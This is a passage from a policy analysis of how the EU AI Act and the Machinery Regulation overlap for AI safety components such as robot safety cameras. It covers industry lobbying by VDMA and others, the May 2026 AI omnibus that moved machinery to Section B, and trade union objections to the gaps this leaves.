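| Frozen network, camera system built by the robot's maker and not sold separately | Self-assessment, together with the rest of the robot | Item 6: notified body for the camera system |
| Network that keeps learning on site | Item 5 or 6: notified body | Item 5 or 6: notified body |

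The camera is always a safety component under the AI Act, and the European Commission gives almost the same camera as an example in its draft guidelines. The camera is therefore high-risk wherever item 5 or 6 applies.

The dispute may matter less than it seems for the frozen camera sold separately. Even if it is a Part B product, as CEMA argues, the Commission would treat it as high-risk, and the supplier would need a notified body until standards covered the AI Act's requirements. Certification might also be less work if the device already has a type-examination certificate under the old Directive, because a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

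The choice of reading matters most when the robot's maker develops the frozen system itself. Under CEMA's reading, no notified body assesses the system and it is not high-risk. Under Intertek's reading, a notified body must assess it and the AI Act's duties follow. The network and the possible injury are the same either way, and the same as for the camera sold separately.

If the network keeps learning at the customer's factory, it might learn to ignore a curtain that keeps causing false stops, and then also ignore a worker in similar colours. Both readings cover this camera, but with current methods its manufacturer may be unable to prove to a notified body that it will stay safe.

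The case is harder if a supplier collects images from its customers, retrains the network in its own laboratory and sends out a new frozen version every few months. The camera never learns by itself, but its behaviour changes over the years. CEMA's reading would probably exclude it, although a customer might notice little difference from a camera that learns on site.

### The request for more time

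In September 2025 four European associations asked the Commission to delay the rules. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* names them as CECE (construction equipment), CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden equipment) and FEM (materials handling). Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) asked that items 5 and 6 apply no sooner than 24 months after the Commission's guide to the Regulation had settled the meaning of those items. It also asked for a later date for two cybersecurity requirements.

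The associations' main argument about AI was that safety functions are built deep into a machine's design, so a company that misjudges whether its software needs assessment by a notified body may have to choose a different architecture. A fixed delay could have addressed this, but the associations tied the delay they sought to a guide with no firm completion date.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected to this open-ended delay. It noted that notified bodies can qualify to assess AI without harmonised standards, by showing that their staff are competent and demonstrating their procedures on test models. ETUC also argued that the Regulation was already clear enough. This second argument is less convincing, because ETUC wrote as if the Regulation covered every AI safety function, which CEMA disputes.

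VDMA was not one of the four signatories. The 15 demands in its position paper of November 2025 include consistent definitions and more self-assessment, but not a delay to items 5 and 6. VDMA may have sympathised with the request, but there is no good reason to attribute it to VDMA.

The associations soon dropped the AI part. Their January 2026 version, CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), concerns only cybersecurity. CEMA had joined the original four, and VDMA was again absent. IBF Solutions reports that the signatories gave no reason for the change and suggests they may have hoped to improve their chances on cybersecurity. Items 5 and 6 still apply from 20 January 2027.

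### Guidance still to come

The guide that the associations wanted to base the delay on is still unfinished. Work began in January 2025, with a separate subgroup for AI safety functions and safety software. By April 2026, the subgroup's members held such a "wide variety of positions" that its leader wrote a base text for them to comment on, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

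The expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. They cover protection against corruption and the safety of control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November that the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission still aimed to publish the whole guide by the end of the year.

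Even a finished guide might not end the dispute. The European Commission confirmed in April 2026 that the guide will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Until it does, a manufacturer that treats its frozen network as exempt risks having a market surveillance authority disagree after the machine is on the market.

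## Why did VDMA call this double regulation, and what did the 2026 amendment change?

VDMA objected to the overlap between the two laws while both were still proposals. In a September 2021 factsheet, it complained that the AI Act would treat AI in the safety components of machines as high-risk even where the Machinery Directive already covered those machines. It agreed with some of the Act's principles, such as good data management and appropriate transparency. But it thought legislators should not fix the risk class in advance, because this left manufacturers too little room to analyse each application and choose measures that fit it.

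By 2026 VDMA was calling the problem "double regulation". Hartmut Rauen, its deputy executive director, used the phrase in a statement on the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus on AI. VDMA wanted relief for industrial AI and said this would not create loopholes, because "machine safety is already strictly regulated – including the use of AI".

### How much was double?

One notified body could check compliance with both laws, but manufacturers still had to meet two overlapping sets of requirements. VDMA's complaint was justified to that extent.

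But the two sets were far from identical. Spain, Slovenia and Denmark's *AI omnibus simplification without deregulation*, an informal paper on the negotiations, argued that sector laws were not designed to deal with training data, bias, AI-specific human oversight or adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to fool a model). This is not entirely true of the Machinery Regulation, which has rules on self-evolving systems and requires that people can always correct them. The argument is stronger for training data. A camera trained on too few pictures of crouching people may overlook a crouching worker, and the AI Act requires the developer to look for such gaps in the data.

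VDMA could reply that the Machinery Regulation already requires the camera to be safe, whatever causes a failure. That would be a good answer for a conventional control system, because tests can show fairly well whether the system is safe. But tests are not enough for a trained network, so an assessor also has to look at how the developer built it. The AI Act's requirements therefore partly duplicated the Machinery Regulation and partly added to it.

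### VDMA's demands in the negotiations

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The proposal contained no amendment to the Machinery Regulation, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). (The Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, where the department is based.)

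In a position paper during the negotiations, VDMA asked legislators to move machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply to Section B products only through their sector's own law. VDMA complained that negotiators had added complicated new provisions to this solution. It preferred to keep the original text if negotiators could not agree on a substantial simplification, because a halfway solution might create even more confusion.

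VDMA opposed wording about changes to the essential health and safety requirements and referred legislators to those already in the Machinery Regulation. In effect, it wanted the AI Act to stop applying directly to machinery, without the Act's requirements being added to the Machinery Regulation.

In the paper, VDMA also commented on a compromise from the Council presidency with smaller changes. One would have let the Commission use implementing acts to limit the AI Act where a sector law had similar requirements for AI. VDMA objected that the Council would have very little power to stop such acts and said delegated acts would be better. It thought a priority rule would be simpler still.

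VDMA took this rule from Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation, which governs overlaps with other EU product laws. If one of those laws covers a product's risk more specifically, the Machinery Regulation does not apply to that risk. VDMA wanted the same rule in Article 8 of the AI Act. The maker of a robot with a safety camera could then follow the machinery rules on recording safety decisions instead of the AI Act's rules on logs. The AI Act's rules on training data would still apply if the machinery law did not cover the risks from poor data.

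The rule would have needed no further legislation, but it is unclear which law is "more specific" for a camera on a robot, because the Machinery Regulation is more specific about machines and the AI Act about AI. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to build a safe control system covers every way the camera might fail, which would leave little of the AI Act to apply. An authority could argue the opposite. Spain, Slovenia and Denmark criticised a similar test of whether sector rules were "equivalent", because member states would interpret it differently and companies would look for the least demanding route.

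### The deal of 7 May 2026

Many organisations and governments besides VDMA wanted changes to the rules for industrial AI. Ten governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked for clarity on the overlap with machinery law and for more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. This was less than VDMA wanted. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, and the liberal Renew group wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI. The European Conservatives and Reformers wanted lighter rules for systems unrelated to safety. Together, the three groups were close to a majority.

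Other industry associations lobbied for the move to Section B. More than 50 signed the *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), led by the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE. They included the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the German digital association Bitkom, and two of the machinery associations that had earlier asked to delay items 5 and 6.

Talks between Parliament and Council broke down in late April over AI in products that sector laws already regulated, according to Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026). Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that in the next round, negotiators argued about industrial AI until they reached a deal at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the machinery amendment came at short notice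 and remained contentious for a long time.

Industry mostly welcomed the deal. Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) praised it for avoiding duplicate testing and documentation, but said it fell short of what was possible and necessary.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

On the day of the deal, DIGITALEUROPE estimated in its press release *AI omnibus* (2026) that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. The only source it gives for this figure is *European AI Standards* by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI.

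Kilian and colleagues report much lower figures from individual companies. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of management's time. A medical technology company estimated certification costs of more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. DIGITALEUROPE did not show how it reached €600,000. The sum of €100,000, €200,000 and €300,000 matches that total, but it would combine the costs of different companies in different industries.

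The larger problem is that these estimates cover the full cost of complying with the AI Act and do not separate the part that duplicates machinery law. Kilian and colleagues remark that such costs "might seem reasonable" for providers of high-risk AI. Moving machinery to Section B also does not eliminate the costs if the same duties return through the Machinery Regulation. The €600,000 is therefore not a credible estimate of what a machine maker saves.

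The study better supports the complaint about deadlines. Kilian and colleagues found that companies needed at least 12 months to implement the AI standards and would have had only about six. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI, so he has ties both to companies that bear compliance costs and to a business that could earn money from them.

### What VDMA asked for and what legislators adopted

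VDMA's requests had mixed success in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| VDMA's request | Adopted law |
|---|---|
| Move machinery to Section B | Yes |
| Add no wording on new health and safety requirements for AI | No. The Commission must add such requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Failing the move, let the more specific law take priority | No. The Commission must instead specify where AI Act duties may be limited because a Section A law gives at least equal protection |
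| Use delegated acts, not implementing acts, to limit the overlap | Yes, but only for products still in Section A |
| Exclude components that a product needs in order to function from the AI Act's definition of a safety component | No |
| Let manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure when a product contains high-risk AI | Yes, but only for products still in Section A |
| Allow "other recognised means" alongside harmonised standards in Article 43 | No |

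The second row matters most because the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. VDMA got the move it wanted, but it also got the kind of addition it had opposed.

The idea for the provision on the choice of assessment procedure came from the presidency, and VDMA supported it. The provision is almost identical to the text in VDMA's paper, but that is no evidence that VDMA was responsible for it. The provision also no longer helps machine makers directly, because Article 43(3) applies only to Section A products.

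The move also affected notified bodies. Those that assess high-risk AI in Section A products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery bodies no longer have to do this for machines, which may make it easier to find one. But they also don't have to meet the AI Act's own competence requirements, so their expertise in AI depends on how strictly authorities apply the machinery rules.

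### A narrower safety component

Under the amended AI Act, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as convenience, automation or performance does not count as a safety component. But legislators kept the second half of the old definition, so a component still counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, even if it was not designed to protect them.

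The change is therefore smaller than it first appears. AI that adjusts the speed of a metal press is still a safety component if a malfunction could injure the operator, while AI that only sorts finished parts by colour is not. The amendment may matter most where a failure could damage only property, because the exception that brings performance and convenience functions back into the definition refers only to "health and safety".

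VDMA wanted to go further and match the definition in the Machinery Regulation. Its extra clause would have limited safety components to those that a product can run without, or that the manufacturer could replace with normal components. A driverless vehicle, for example, cannot run without its navigation software, and it may hit someone if the software fails. The adopted definition covers this software, whereas VDMA's clause could have excluded it, although the clause could also be read as applying only to components designed for protection.

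### Article 6(1) still decides

Under Section B, Article 6(1) of the AI Act still applies to machinery, along with a few provisions on matters such as real-world testing and changes to other laws. The new duty in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), either as a safety component of a machine or as a machinery product in its own right. AI covered by the Machinery Regulation was never automatically high-risk, although Table.Media reported that it would "no longer automatically" be so. Apart from the new definition, the test for machinery has hardly changed.

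The disputes about "self-evolving" systems and Part B products therefore also apply to the new requirements. On Part B, the UK government shares the Commission's reading. Its memorandum, published by the Department for the Economy, treats a product's AI as high-risk even if the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Products outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation are not affected. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the test at present.

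The AI Act's limit on self-assessment of Part B products with high-risk AI no longer applies to machinery, but a similar limit could return in 2028. A Part B manufacturer can self-assess only by using standards that cover all the relevant requirements, which will then include the new requirements on AI.

Article 20(10), which the omnibus added to the Machinery Regulation, may solve this problem. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, a system that follows the AI Act's standards will be presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III. But self-assessment under Part B also depends on standards written for the particular category of machine, and the AI Act's standards are general. Legislators did not say whether general standards would be enough. The UK government expects the existing assessment routes to remain open.

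### From January 2027 to August 2028

When the Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, a manufacturer of a self-evolving safety function will need a notified body and have to meet Annex III in its current form. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to the product.

Article 20(10) will be of limited use in this period because the standards it relies on are late and the Commission has not yet written most of the requirements for which it gives a presumption of conformity. EUROGIP points out that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise manufacturers to assess risks according to current technical standards even without harmonised ones, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A company that follows draft AI standards might therefore gain useful evidence of safety, but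 no legal presumption of conformity.

### The unions' objections

ETUC, the trade union confederation, criticised the move in Social Europe in August 2026. It gave the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC argued that the omnibus leaves such systems without equivalent AI rules until the Commission acts, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work.

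There is a gap, but the move to Section B did not cause most of it. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so the forklift's maker would not have had to follow them before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. ETUC also overstated the gap when it wrote that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The Regulation has requirements for self-evolving systems, including records of safety-related decisions. It is also uncertain whether the AI Act would have covered the forklift at all. Under the narrow reading of "self-evolving", it would not have if the maker built the braking system itself and the system's network no longer learns.

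The move from Section A to Section B creates a new risk after August 2028. The AI Act's requirements now depend on a delegated act, whereas under Section A they would have taken effect that month without further action. If the Commission adopts the delegated act late, or Parliament or the Council blocks it, the gap will continue.

ETUC is also right that standards cannot replace the law. If the delegated act left out a safeguard, the AI Act's standards could not restore it.

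Workers could also lose the right to be told about a high-risk AI system before their employer uses it at work, a protection ETUC did not mention in the article. The AI Act requires employers to give this notice, but its duties for companies that use AI no longer apply to machinery, and the delegated act does not have to reflect them. Other workplace laws may require similar notice, but the omnibus does not.

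According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC also criticised the deal for weakening oversight of machinery and for letting the Commission take more AI systems out of the AI Act without a new law. The final text restricts this power. The Commission can limit specific duties only where a sector law gives at least equal protection, and Parliament or the Council can object.

### The delegated act

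To address the concern about safety, legislators required the Commission in the omnibus to ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act, and the recitals describe the deadline of 2 August 2028 as a way to avoid a legal gap. This is a real commitment, but the words "consistent" and "reflected" leave room for changes. The UK government thinks the Commission may be able to adapt and streamline the requirements for machinery. That could remove real duplication, such as the two sets of rules on logs, or weaken the rules on training data. ETUC wants unions and occupational safety experts involved in the drafting, and a clear timetable well ahead of the deadline.

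Social Europe reported in August that the Commission had started amending the Machinery Regulation, but by early December 2026 it had apparently not published a draft. Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, extendable by another two. To allow the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the act by the start of April 2028. Adoption at that point would leave manufacturers four months before the deadline. Kilian and colleagues found that companies needed three times as long to implement AI standards.
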